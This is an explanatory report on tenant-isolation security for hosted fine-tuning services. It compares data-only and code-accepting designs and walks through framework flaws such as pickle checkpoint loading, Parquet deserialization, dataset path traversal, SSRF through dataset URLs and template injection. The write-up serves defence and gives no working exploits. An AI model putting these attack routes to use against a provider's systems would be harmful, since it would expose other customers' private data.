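# Data-only and code-accepting designs for hosted fine-tuning and custom training

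## What does a customer hand to a hosted training service?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does one kind of work better or answers in a particular style. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on a few hundred past claims letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Fine-tuning needs GPUs, the specialised processors on which most AI training runs, and these are expensive and hard to manage. Several companies therefore sell it as a hosted service. The buyer sends material over the internet, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the buyer then uses the trained model there or downloads it.

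The customer is the account holder who submits a training job, though security writing often says "tenant". Providers have good reason to run customers' jobs on a shared pool of machines, since most jobs are small. Tuning a small model on a thousand examples costs between $5 and $50, according to a May 2026 estimate in the independent guide *Fine-tuning platforms*. At that price, no provider can keep idle hardware for each customer. But one customer's training data may include medical notes or source code, and the provider's own systems hold passwords and other customers' files. The tenant boundary is the line that a customer's job must not cross to reach other customers' data or the provider's own systems.

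The code closest to that line is the training framework, the software that runs training. The usual example is PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, along with related libraries that read data, turn text into numbers and load models. Researchers wrote much of this code to run on their own files and machines, and like any large body of code it has flaws. How much a flaw matters depends on what the service lets a customer send. For example, a bug in the code that opens saved models is of little use to an attacker if the service never opens a saved model from outside. Whether harmful training examples can make the tuned model misbehave is a question about the model, separate from the security of the service.

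### One job, from request to finished model

A data-only service accepts a dataset and a fixed list of settings and runs the provider's own training code on them. OpenAI has run one of the best-known services of this kind, which it is now closing. According to its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer supplies a text file in which each line is a complete example in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Each example contains a prompt and the answer the model should give. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100.

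The customer uploads the file through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The request includes a secret key that identifies the account, and OpenAI stores the file and returns an identifier for it. A second request creates the job and needs only the file's identifier and the name of a base model. The customer may also choose the number of epochs (full passes through the dataset), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). The customer supplies nothing else, and OpenAI chooses and runs every program that handles the file from then on.

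The files can be outside the provider's own storage. Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, made tuning of its document-reading model generally available in April 2026. According to Snowflake's *Fine-tuning arctic-extract models (General availability)* (2026), the training dataset can refer to documents in an "internal stage", which is storage inside Snowflake, or an "external" one, which is cloud storage elsewhere. The job has to fetch files from the locations named in the dataset, so some process in the system needs permission to read them.

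Next, the provider's code prepares the data. It reads each line, checks that the expected fields are there and arranges the conversation in the layout the model requires. A tokenizer then splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. These steps are simple, but they are the first point at which the provider's software has to interpret bytes that a stranger wrote. According to its documentation, Together AI, a company that tunes and hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), accepts either JSON lines or Parquet, a compressed format for large tables. Supporting a second format requires a second parser, which may have its own bugs.

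Then the GPUs start work. A model consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. At each step the training code runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a loss, a single number for how far the model's output lay from the wanted answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Finally it moves each weight a little the other way. In its simplest form the update is

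w ← w − ηg

where w is the weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate. With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and three epochs, the loop runs 300 times. OpenAI's worked example is much smaller, with 1,700 tokens over ten epochs, and the job finished about fifteen minutes after the customer created it.

Many services train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of an unchanged base model, instead of updating every weight. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, where r is a small number such as 16. The tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If m and n are both 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Together AI estimates that LoRA trains 0.1% to 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning, and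 uses LoRA by default.

The service saves checkpoints during and after the run. A checkpoint is a file of model weights, sometimes with other program objects such as the state of the training run. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, because a model sometimes performs better early on, before it starts to memorise its examples.

The services differ in the last step, deployment. OpenAI does not give the customer the weights. It returns a model name that begins with "ft:", and the customer sends prompts to that name as to any other model. Customers who tune open-weight models can usually download the result. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) tells the university's researchers that the adapter from a Together AI job is a portable file, which they can copy to their own cluster and load into vLLM, a program for serving models. Meta also says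 that it lets customers of its Llama API download the tuned model. A customer can instead leave the adapter with Together AI, which serves it from dedicated machines and can attach several adapters to one running copy of the base model.

The output of one job soon becomes the input of another program, which is sometimes another training job. OpenAI, for example, accepts the name of a previously tuned model as a starting point, and the model file never leaves the company. On other services, the customer may download the file and upload it again.

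### Why opening a file can run code

That round trip is risky mainly because of pickle, the standard way to save objects in Python, the language of most training code. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can make Python import a function and call it with arguments from the file. Opening a stranger's pickle file with the ordinary loader in effect runs the stranger's program with all the permissions of the process that opened it.

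PyTorch has long used pickle inside its checkpoint files. A customer who can send weights may well be able to get the provider to load a pickle file, while one who can send only lines of JSON has no obvious way to do so.

### The range of designs

Many customers want more control than a dataset and three settings allow. A training-step API gives them that control by letting them call individual training operations from a program on their own machine. The leading example is Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the interface as four calls, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state. The customer writes the training loop, the loss and the rewards, and keeps all of that code. A surrogate-loss method lets the customer send the effect of a custom loss to the service as numbers rather than code.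 Thinking Machines Lab manages the GPUs and stores the checkpoints.

Reinforcement fine-tuning creates a similar demand. The model learns from scores that a function called a grader gives its answers. Customers have their own ideas of a good answer, so they want to write their own graders. OpenAI's API reference, *Fine Tuning*, lists calls for validating a grader and for running one on OpenAI's side.

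Some customers want to start from a model that the provider does not offer. Together AI's "bring your own model" option lets them use one from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site where anyone can publish weights.

At the far end of the range, a code-accepting service runs the customer's script or container (a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs) on the provider's machines. Modal, a cloud company that rents out GPUs by the hour, is one example. The sample job in *Fine-tuning platforms* is an ordinary Python function that loads a Llama model through Unsloth, an open-source tuning library, then trains it and saves the result to storage. The customer picks every library and can add any other code to the function.

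| What the customer controls | Example in late 2026 | What the customer sends | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and settings only | Together AI, managed jobs | A JSON-lines or Parquet file, a base model's name, a few settings | The provider's training code on the provider's machines |
| Training-step API | Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab | Training examples and calls to four operations | Loop, loss and rewards on the customer's machine; gradients and updates on the provider's GPUs |
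| Small grader scripts | OpenAI, existing customers only, new jobs until 15 December 2026 | A dataset, settings and a scoring function | The provider runs both the training and the grader |
| Uploaded weights or adapters | Together AI, "bring your own model" | A dataset and a pointer to a model on the Hugging Face Hub | The provider loads the outside files and trains on its machines |
| Customer script or container | Modal, as in *Fine-tuning platforms* | A program and its choice of libraries | The customer's code runs on the provider's machines |

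The rows describe products, and one company often sells several. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* covers a service where customers write the training loop themselves, which the company sells alongside its managed jobs. Fireworks AI's *Choose Serverless or Dedicated Training* describes a similar pair: managed jobs, where the company controls the loop, and a separate training API that follows Tinker's pattern. A buyer therefore can't infer much about the security design from the provider's name.

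The kind of input a customer provides also doesn't determine how much infrastructure customers share. Fireworks AI's training API lets a customer rent dedicated machines, billed by time, or use a "shared pooled trainer", billed by the token. The shared version trains only LoRA adapters, which makes sharing easier because several jobs can use one frozen copy of the base model while each trains its own small set of extra weights. This restriction also suggests that the cheaper, shared version has to separate customers within machines, and perhaps programs, that they use at the same time. The same API calls could therefore need different isolation depending on which option the customer picked.

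### What is still open in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs, and on 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers were to lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), citing the company's notice, reported on 4 December that OpenAI had brought that date forward to 15 December 2026.

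Existing tuned models keep working after the cutoff until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. For many customers that will be soon after the cutoff, because OpenAI retires GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, told customers in February 2026 that they could keep tuning GPT-4o there if they started by 31 March. It promised to keep deployments running until 31 March 2027 and to accept GPT-4o training until at least the end of September 2026, but it did not guarantee training after that.

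Data-only tuning is still available. Together AI and Fireworks AI both sell managed jobs, and Snowflake's service is only months old. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also has a broad set of ready-made trainers. Its *AI Model Customization Job Submission* documents trainers for learning from labelled examples, human preferences and rewards that a program can verify. By default, these trainers run on "serverless" compute, meaning AWS picks and manages the machines and the customer never sees them.

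When fine-tuning finishes, OpenAI gives the customer a model name to call, while Together AI, an open-weight service, provides the model as a file that the customer can store, edit and upload to another provider.

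## When does a framework flaw become a way across the tenant boundary?

Whether a flaw in the training framework opens a way across the tenant boundary depends on two conditions, both of which must hold. The customer must be able to supply the input that triggers the flaw (reach), and the compromised process must be able to read or do something the customer isn't already allowed to (excess authority).

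Suppose a bug in a dataset reader lets an attacker run commands inside the training process. If that process holds a storage password that opens every customer's folder, the attacker can now read everyone's data. A temporary password for the attacker's own folder would give them access only to files they uploaded themselves.

Let P be everything the compromised process can read or do, including over the network with the passwords it holds. Let C be everything the customer is already allowed to read or do. The excess authority is P \ C, the part of P outside C. A flaw leads across the tenant boundary only if the customer can trigger it and P \ C is not empty.

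Some of that excess authority is hard to remove. OpenAI keeps its models' weights secret, but any process that trains one of those models has to hold the weights, so it always has more authority than the customer. A service that tunes open-weight models doesn't have this problem, because the customer could download the base model anyway. But if it trains several customers' adapters in a single process, a flaw triggered by one customer could expose the other customers' examples in memory.

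An attacker confined to a process with no excess authority may look for a second bug in whatever isolates that process, usually the operating system's kernel. Any running program can send requests to the kernel, and the kernel controls everything on its machine, so a serious kernel bug normally meets both conditions of the same test when customers share a machine.

### Cutting reach or cutting authority

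A provider can cut reach, excess authority, or both. A code-accepting service can do little about reach, because the customer picks the libraries and may call any function in them with any arguments. The service therefore has to rely on cutting excess authority.

On a well-isolated code-accepting service, a customer who exploits a PyTorch bug gains only the ability to run code in their own container, which they already had because they could put that code in their script. The tenant boundary therefore depends on the kernel, the GPU driver (the software through which programs operate the GPU), any credentials the provider left within the container's reach, and the network, rather than on the framework. Each of these must hold up against someone who is already running code of their choice.

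By contrast, a data-only service makes most framework flaws unreachable, and the few that remain reachable are on the tenant boundary. GitLab, a software-development platform, lists memory-corruption bugs in PyTorch functions such as *torch.lstm_cell*, *torch.jit.script* and *torch.nn.utils.rnn.unpack_sequence*. Exploiting any of these requires local access, roughly the ability to run something on the machine. A customer who can only send lines of JSON doesn't choose which functions run, and so can't readily reach these bugs. A customer of a code-accepting service can call all three functions but gains nothing by exploiting them, because that customer can already run code on the machine.

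A data-only service still exposes the code that handles the customer's bytes: the downloader, the file reader, the tokenizer, and any later step whose behaviour depends on the length or content of the text. Any account holder can reach that code. Because the provider wrote or chose every program in the job, it may not have considered that an attacker could take over the job, and may have given it broad permissions. If it has, one parser bug can do more harm than many PyTorch bugs would in a careful code-accepting service.

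### A flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's checkpoint loader has a setting called *weights_only*, meant to make pickle files safer to open by limiting the loader to the instructions needed to rebuild weights and a few simple kinds of data. In January 2026 the project disclosed that a malicious file could get past this restriction.

OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou and lists two missing checks. Pickle has instructions that add entries to a dictionary, Python's table of names and values, but the loader didn't check that the object receiving the entry was a dictionary. It also accepted files whose declared number of elements didn't match the data present. Such mismatches are dangerous in general because a program that treats a block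 of ten four-byte numbers as if it held 1,000 may read or write 3,960 bytes that belong to something else. An attacker who controls such a write can sometimes change what the program does next.

The flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affects all versions of PyTorch before 2.10.0, which fixes it. GitLab links the identifier to PyTorch's own advisory.

The severity score of 8.8 out of 10 is a poor guide for a hosted service because the scorers assumed that an attacker must persuade somebody to open the file. That step is unnecessary at a service that automatically loads what customers upload, so the score there is if anything too low. It is far too high for a data-only service, where no customer can deliver the file. The scorers also marked the flaw's scope as "unchanged", which means they counted only harm within the authority of the vulnerable software itself. This is consistent with the advisory, which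 describes successful attackers getting code execution "in the context of the victim's process". Only the provider knows whether that process can open other customers' folders.

### The same flaw in five designs

A data-only service never loads a customer-made checkpoint, so customers cannot reach the flaw in the loader. This holds only if they must choose the base model from the provider's list. If the base-model field accepts any Hugging Face Hub address, the service is accepting uploaded weights.

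Similarly, a customer of a training-step API cannot supply a malicious checkpoint if the service loads only checkpoints it wrote itself. An upload feature would let a customer do so.

If PyTorch is installed where the grader runs, a customer could write a grader script that loads a malicious checkpoint. That would compromise the grader's process, which was already running the customer's code. The training process is safe as long as it receives only a score from the grader. If the two share a process, or a folder from which the trainer loads files, the customer can reach the trainer without a PyTorch bug.

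The flaw matters most on services that take uploaded weights or adapters, because customers supply the kind of file that triggers it and the provider's process opens that file. A provider that accepted pickle-based checkpoints and ran PyTorch 2.9 in January 2026 exposed the flaw to its customers, and the possible damage depended on what the loading process could access. The provider could have kept customers from reaching the flaw by refusing pickle-based formats, or limited the damage by opening each file in a process with access only to that job.

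A customer on a code-accepting service can trigger the flaw at will, and can install an old version of PyTorch to do so, but they gain nothing if the isolation is sound.

Now suppose the flaw is instead in the code that reads Parquet tables. The code uses a length from the file's header without checking it, so a crafted table can corrupt memory. Such bugs do occur in file readers. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the maintainers of Pillow, a popular image library, fixed flaws that let crafted images run commands.

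The data-only service was safe from the checkpoint flaw but is exposed to this one, because its customers send Parquet tables. The service that takes uploaded weights is exposed to both flaws, since its customers also send a dataset. The training-step API avoids this flaw if the customer's own machine reads the table and sends only the resulting examples. The API still has to decode those requests, so its own parser could have flaws, though that parser is probably simpler. Nothing changes for the code-accepting service.

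| Design | Flaw in the checkpoint loader | Hypothetical flaw in the Parquet reader | Who updates the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and settings only | Out of reach | Reachable; harm depends on what the reading process holds | Provider |
| Training-step API | Out of reach if the service loads only its own checkpoints | Out of reach if the customer's machine reads the table | Provider on the training machines, customer on their own |
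| Small grader scripts | Reachable inside the grader, where the customer's code already runs | Reachable through the dataset | Provider |
| Uploaded weights or adapters | Reachable if the provider opens pickle-based files; harm depends on what the loading process holds | Reachable through the dataset | Provider |
| Customer script or container | Reachable, with nothing to gain if isolation is sound | Reachable, with nothing to gain if isolation is sound | Customer |

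An attacker could also combine the two flaws. Someone who takes over the training process through the Parquet reader controls the checkpoint that the process saves. If a separate serving program then opens that checkpoint with an old loader, the attacker can exploit the checkpoint flaw even at a service where customers can't upload models. A provider deciding whether a flaw is reachable therefore has to consider the files its own jobs write.

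### What the framework projects promise

The two best-known framework projects say openly that they guarantee little. The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends running such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch, such as a container or virtual machine. PyTorch's maintainers rate safetensors, a format that supports much less than pickle, as the safest choice for sharing weights. They describe the *weights_only* loader as "secure to our knowledge" but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

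That hedge was needed, because the loader in version 2.6.0 was itself vulnerable to CVE-2026-24747. In an earlier case, CVE-2025-32434, a researcher had already got code to run through the restricted loader. The researcher noted in the report, which OSV reproduces, that people turn the setting on precisely because the documentation calls it safe. Two breaks in under a year don't make the setting useless, but a provider shouldn't rely on it alone to protect other customers' data from an uploaded file.

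The PyTorch advice on sandboxes lists containers as an example, but PyTorch's security notes for TorchServe, its program for serving models, warn that loading an untrusted model archive inside a container "does not guarantee isolation". The TorchServe warning is the better guide for a hosted service, because containers on one machine normally share a kernel.

The policy for TensorFlow, Google's framework, covers shared services in more detail. It warns that any customer who provides a model, a computation graph or a checkpoint can execute code in the context of the service. Operators are responsible for designing the isolation between customers, and the project doesn't treat problems caused by missing isolation as TensorFlow vulnerabilities. The policy also asks operators to isolate models from one another on the network, so that one customer can't send work to run under another's identity.

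TensorFlow considers untrusted input safe in PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV, its own protocol-buffer format and two raw formats, based on the security history of its readers. It recommends a sandbox for anything else, which includes JSON lines and Parquet, the two formats that Together AI accepts for datasets. Even when customers send only data, then, a framework's developers may not vouch for the format. The list covers only TensorFlow's own readers, so it doesn't show that a PyTorch-based service is unsafe.

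PyTorch doesn't count any of the topics in its section on secure use as vulnerabilities. That section covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs and PyTorch's distributed features. TensorFlow counts memory corruption in its operations as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. It also excludes cases where one model crashes a whole server, and it refers GPU attacks to the hardware's maker.

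Public vulnerability records show these exclusions. A 2024 report described how an attacker could run code through PyTorch's remote-procedure feature, which lets machines in one training job call functions on each other. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) has been withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same reason for rejection and offers no mitigation that meets the company's criteria. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a crash in a pooling function. The database marks it as disputed and refers to PyTorch's warning about unknown models.

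A withdrawn vulnerability report can still describe a real risk. PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks, so anybody on the same network can execute code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. The project documents this behaviour, which is reasonable on a private cluster. On a code-accepting service where two customers' jobs share a network, one customer could connect to the other's job and take it over. The network provides the reach, and the excess authority is everything the second job holds. Separation between tenants would again depend on the framework, and no patch would come because the framework would be working as designed.

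So a provider can't rely on vulnerability notices alone for its security, because the projects have said in advance that some dangers will never appear in them. It can do better by borrowing from TensorFlow's reporting rules, which require anyone who reports a vulnerability to explain who can exploit it and what they gain by doing so. Those are the two conditions of reach and excess authority, and a provider can ask the same questions about every documented behaviour as well as every bug.

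### Strangers' files in a customer's own job

A framework flaw can also do harm when the customer isn't the attacker. An honest customer may download a model from a public site and load it into their own job, where the flaw lets a stranger's code run alongside the customer's private data. Isolation between customers doesn't help, because the code is running inside the customer's own job.

Libraries built on PyTorch had several such flaws in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three in Diffusers, an image-generation library, that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) describes a checkpoint flaw with the same result in a library of image models, fixed in version 1.0.26. CERT/CC, the vulnerability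 coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a milder flaw in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers, the most common library for language models, saved a stranger's Python file to disk before checking whether the user had agreed to custom code, though they still refused to run the file without consent.

Malicious models are rare on Hugging Face, at least in the form that a scan can find. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious models. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, though a download isn't proof of an infection. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of model files, so it was aimed at people running models on their own computers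 and would have done little on a provider's training machines.

The two-condition test still works here if we compare the process's authority with that of whoever wrote the file. The customer's process can read data that the stranger who wrote the file could not. Customers on code-accepting services therefore have their own reason to patch PyTorch, even though the provider's boundary doesn't depend on it, and to limit each job to the data it needs. If a company's jobs all share one account-wide storage password, a malicious model loaded in an intern's experiment can read the payroll project's dataset.

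On a service that accepts uploaded weights, a stranger's malicious file also puts the provider at risk, because the provider's own process fetches and opens it when a customer chooses that public model in good faith. The attacker only needs to publish a model and get a customer to pick it. Since this doesn't require an account with the service, checking customers' identities at sign-up doesn't prevent it.

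### Who has to install the fix

On a data-only service, the provider does all the patching. One update protects every customer at once, and customers usually can't see which version is running. The provider can prioritize flaws by whether an attacker can reach them. The security tracker of Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, had 39 entries for PyTorch on 4 December 2026, with 34 marked as vulnerable in the trixie release. A data-only provider can leave most of these for a scheduled update, because the attacker would need to supply a model file or call a function directly. But a bug in the dataset reader can't wait for that update. To tell which flaws are urgent, the provider needs an accurate list of the programs that handle customers' data and the files those programs pass on.

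Framework flaws are hardest to manage for providers that open customers' checkpoints. Eight of Debian's entries are recent reports, nearly all about code that loads or converts saved models, and the tracker listed no fix for any of them in any Debian release. Upgrading doesn't fully solve the problem either. Version 2.10.0 repairs the restricted loader, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) reports another unsafe loader in that version, for the pt2 format, and that the project had been told but had not responded. These providers need to cut excess authority before the next flaw is reported, because a patch may not be available then.

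Fixes also arrive late when they have to pass through other software. vLLM, the serving program, once had a flaw that let a malicious model run code on its host, and its developers responded by turning on *weights_only*. According to *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass*, a notice republished by the security company Corgea, this did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, because the restricted loader was itself flawed. An operator who updated vLLM but not PyTorch would have thought the problem was fixed. Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6.0 would have fixed the loader flaw but not CVE-2026-24747. Debian still listed that vulnerability as unfixed in two releases, bookworm and trixie, more than ten months after disclosure, although training machines often get PyTorch from the project's own packages. TensorFlow generally batches its security fixes into quarterly releases.

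With a training-step API, the provider updates the machines that compute gradients, and the customer maintains the program on their own computer, including the software it uses to read datasets.

On a code-accepting service, the customer chooses the framework version and has to update it. Some customers will keep an old version for years so that their results stay reproducible, and the provider can allow this without risk to others as long as its isolation holds. A provider that supplies ready-made containers becomes partly responsible for updates, because customers will reasonably assume that the contents are current. The provider's own urgent patches are for the kernel and the GPU driver. These are awkward to install because they generally require restarting machines, and customers' training runs on those machines may be days from finishing.

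## What can a dataset and a list of settings reach?

A data-only job takes two inputs from outside, the request that creates it and the dataset. The request is easier to defend because providers publish a schema for it, listing the allowed fields and their types. *How to fine-tune your custom model* gives the schema for the service run by Nebius, a cloud company that tunes open-weight models. *Create fine-tuning job* covers OpenAI's service, and a guide from Fireworks AI lists that company's settings and limits.

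| Kind of field | Nebius | OpenAI | Fireworks AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Epochs from 1 to 20, LoRA rank from 8 to 128, learning rate of zero or more | Epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier, each a number or "auto" | LoRA rank in powers of two up to 32; examples × epochs up to 3 million |
| Fixed choice | LoRA on or off, packing on or off | Training method: supervised, preference-based (DPO) or reinforcement | Message role: system, user or assistant |
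| Identifier | Base model, training file, validation file | Base model, training file | Base model or earlier adapter, dataset |
| Free text | Model-name suffix, labels for a charting service, Hugging Face repository name and access token | Labels for a charting service, up to 16 metadata pairs | Labels and key for a charting service |

Numbers and fixed choices are easy to check. Once the provider's code has confirmed that the epoch count is a whole number from 1 to 20, the field can't contain anything else. Text is harder to check because its danger depends on what later programs do with it, and the code that accepts the request may know little about those programs.

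An identifier is text that points to something the provider stores. If the service looks up a file by its ID without checking who owns it, one customer can train on another's data even if the framework has no flaws. Model names need the same check, because a customer may start from a model they tuned earlier. OpenAI's schema names four base models but also accepts any string. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, three of those four models had been shut down by late October 2026, so OpenAI must keep the actual list of allowed models on its servers. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same four names as the only choices.

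Free text becomes risky when a program uses it as a file path. Nebius appends the customer's suffix to the model name. If a provider also used that suffix to name a folder, a suffix containing "../", which means "go up one folder", could place files outside the customer's area. Providers can't ban slashes everywhere because a Hugging Face repository name such as "org/llama-8b-support-ft" needs one. OpenAI limits metadata keys to 64 characters and values to 512, but these length limits don't exclude unsafe characters.

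URLs appear in OpenAI's schema under the reinforcement method, where a grader's input can include an image URL. That method also accepts template text, a formula for combining scores and Python source code. OpenAI's interface is therefore data-only for the supervised and preference methods, but a customer can change that by changing one field.

### What a strict schema keeps out

Customers who write their own PyTorch code can define the model's layers, choose which operators (functions such as matrix multiplication) run, and give them tensors (arrays of numbers) of any shape. On a data-only service, the provider's list fixes the layers and the provider's code picks the operators, so customers can't reach most PyTorch bugs.

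Customers still have some influence over tensor shapes through batch size, text length and LoRA rank. But Fireworks AI allows only six LoRA ranks (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), few enough for the company to test every one.

The schema also keeps out configuration objects. Training libraries often take a large configuration object, and some of its options can name a file to open or a Python class to load. If a provider copies unrecognised fields from the request into this object, customers can set all those options. So a strict schema has to reject unknown fields.

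A published schema doesn't prove what a service enforces. Nebius's guide lists a minimum of zero for the learning rate and a "typical range" of 8 to 32 for batch size, but no maximum for either. Its servers may well apply limits that the guide leaves out.

### Fetching the file

A customer who uploads a dataset directly controls its bytes, size and name. The name is harmless if the provider stores the file under an ID that the provider chooses. Fireworks AI also requires customers who create a dataset through its web API to supply the number of examples. The service should recount them, because code that reserves space for 100 examples and then reads 10,000 has the same kind of mismatch that broke PyTorch's restricted checkpoint loader.

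Some datasets contain locations instead of content, such as web addresses of images or Snowflake's references to documents in external storage. The customer then chooses where the provider's machine connects. In an attack called server-side request forgery, a malicious customer can enter an address inside the provider's network. A common target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get temporary credentials. The provider's machine would request the "image" and receive credentials. If the error message then quoted the content that failed to decode, the customer could read them.

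A file can also hide an address in an optional field. Parquet supports encryption, and a Parquet file can include the address of the server that holds its keys. In 2026, Apache Parquet, the project behind the format, disclosed that its library for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, could pass such an address from the file to the operator's own key-fetching code. If that code didn't check the address, it could send its access token to an attacker's server. The flaw affects only Parquet readers that use this encryption feature.

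### Reading JSON lines, Parquet and image archives

JSON can express text, numbers, true or false, lists and named fields. It is the safest of the common dataset formats because it has no way to name a program to run or another file to open. A record can still contain the same field twice, and if the checking code keeps the first value while the training code keeps the last, the second value is never checked. Fireworks AI lets each example carry a weight, which can be any floating-point number and multiplies that example's loss. Python's standard JSON reader turns 1e400 into infinity, and an infinite weight would ruin the model. This would harm only the customer who sent the weight, unless a shared trainer adds several customers' numbers into one total.

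Parquet is a binary, column-based format with many more features. Programs that read it commonly load a text column as one long string plus a list of offsets marking where each entry begins and ends. If an offset points past the end of the string, code that doesn't check for this would copy neighbouring memory into a training example.

Many Python programs read Parquet files with a library from the Apache Arrow project. Arrow's *Security Considerations* warns that the library's Parquet reader may return invalid data, because checking everything is slow and unnecessary for trusted files. Programs that read untrusted files have to run a separate full validation. The project published its first general security model in February 2026. According to *Introducing a Security Model for Arrow* (2026), maintainers had shared the ideas informally for years without writing them down.

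Reading a dataset can also run code. Pitrou (2023), in *CVE-2023-47248*, announced that a malicious file in Parquet or either of two related formats could run arbitrary code in any application that read it with PyArrow, Arrow's Python library. Every version from 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 had the flaw, and 14.0.1 fixed it. The cause was unsafe deserialization, which also makes pickle files dangerous. A data-only service that accepted Parquet and read it with an affected version would have let any account holder run code on its machines.

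The same kind of flaw has turned up in other libraries. Apache Arrow disclosed one in its R package in 2024. In 2025 Apache Parquet disclosed that its Java module *parquet-avro* could run code while parsing a schema stored in a file's metadata. The first fix, version 1.15.1, still trusted some packages that an attacker could use, so the project released 1.15.2. The remaining problem affected only programs that used either of two reading modes. A Python training service could also be exposed if it uses Java tools to convert data before training.

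An image dataset can also reach other files through the file names it contains. The customer typically sends a compressed folder of images with a table that matches each file name to a caption. VulnCheck's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's *datasets* library, which many training programs use to load data. Versions up to 5.0.0 added the file name from the table to the path of the dataset's folder without checking it. If the folder is /jobs/17/data, the name "../../18/data/train.jsonl" points to another job's file, /jobs/18/data/train.jsonl. The library then copied that file's contents into its output when it saved or published the dataset. The attack ran no code, but a provider whose loading process could read every job's folder would have exposed its customers' data.

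To exploit a related July 2026 flaw, an attacker needs access to the machine. According to OSV's *Datasets Symlink-following Arbitrary File Write via Extractor.extract()* (2026), the attacker could plant a link where the library was about to unpack an archive, redirecting the files elsewhere. This matters mainly where several jobs share a working folder.

| Format | What a file can contain besides examples | Recorded flaw | Needed before use |
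|---|---|---|---|
| JSON lines | Nothing, unless the provider's code treats some text as an address or path | None of the cases above | Limits on size and nesting; one parser for checking and training |
| Parquet | Offsets, compression, schema metadata, a key server's address | Code execution in Python, R and Java readers | A current library, full validation, a memory limit |
| Image archive | File names, links, compressed pictures | File names that led outside the dataset | Names confined to the job's folder; a patched image decoder |

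### When a dataset was a program

Until 2025 the *datasets* library had a much simpler route to code execution. A dataset on the Hugging Face Hub could include a Python script that downloaded and arranged the data, and loading the dataset ran the script. This was convenient for researchers with unusual file layouts, but it meant that a service accepting the name of any Hub dataset was also accepting code.

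Hugging Face had this problem on its own website, which shows previews of datasets. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* says that the company disabled previews for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it", and recommends formats such as CSV and Parquet. Version 4.0.0 of the library, released by July 2025, removed support for scripts, along with the setting that let users consent to running them. The removal caused an error for the user who started another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, when they tried to load a well-known language dataset that still had its script.

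The removal protects only providers that upgraded. A provider that stayed on an older version to keep its results reproducible may still have the old path, and should accept only uploaded files.

### Decoding images and preparing text

Images go through a decoder, usually a large library written partly in C, where a wrong length can corrupt memory. The customer controls the whole compressed file. A data-only service that accepts images has to immediately patch flaws like Pillow's from October 2026, which let an attacker run commands with a crafted image.

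Text goes through a chat template, a small program that puts a conversation into the layout the model expects. Model developers usually write these templates in Jinja, a language for filling text into documents. The arrangement is safe if the provider supplies the template and the template inserts the customer's text only as a value, like a name in a form letter. If the service instead treats the customer's text as part of the template, any instructions in that text will run.

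CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, includes a March 2026 advisory for Giskard Agents, a library for building AI agents. The library's *chat* method used each message it received as a Jinja template, without a sandbox, so any developer who passed a user's message to it let that user run arbitrary code. Jinja's sandbox doesn't fully prevent such attacks. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a 2025 sandbox escape that works for anyone who controls a template's content, which matters more for services that accept customers' own templates.

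Fireworks AI also accepts lists of tools that the model may call, with nested descriptions of each tool's parameters. The template has to traverse that structure, so the customer controls its depth and field names as well as its text.

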